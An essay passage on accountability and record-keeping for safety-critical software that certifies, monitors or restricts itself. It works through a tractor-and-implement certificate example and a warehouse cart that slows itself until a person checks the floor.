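Responsibility is hard to assign when the approval comes from software. Suppose a tractor and an implement compare certificates, the certificates match, and the machines then tip over on a slope. The tractor's manufacturer can point out that its guarantee depended on the implement. The implement's manufacturer can show that every command was accurate, and the farmer can reply that the display showed the combination as safe. In a conventional approval, an applicant argues that the system is safe and an assessor accepts the argument. Here, the manufacturers could agree to take responsibility for the rule that compares certificates, but no person examined its result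 for these two machines.

Investigators also need to find out what the system was doing. The IET recommends controlling and recording the configuration of hardware, software and data throughout a system's life. The A340's fuel computers had overwritten most of their fault records before investigators could read them. If software rewrites itself, a similar loss of records could leave investigators unable to tell which program had been in control. ENTRUST stores earlier versions of its assurance argument, which would help if the record survives the accident.

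The argument against delay is that refusing runtime checks also has risks. Schneider argues in *Safety in Open Systems* that it is no longer safe to assume engineers know a system and its surroundings completely. Rejecting monitors does not make their knowledge complete. Without a monitor, the cart on the newly painted floor would keep its certificate, and its longer stopping distance would go unnoticed until it hit something.

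These two arguments conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different powers. The demand for accountability applies most strongly to software that extends its own permission to operate, while the danger of unmonitored assumptions is mainly a reason to let software restrict itself. The cart could slow itself down whenever it brakes less sharply than usual, and return to full speed only after a person has examined the floor. A false alarm at night might keep it slow until morning, which is tolerable in a warehouse. The same rule could be dangerous in the air, because an aircraft that has just avoided the ground cannot wait for an engineer before the pilot or the autopilot takes over again. Its designers therefore have to decide before the flight when control may return.
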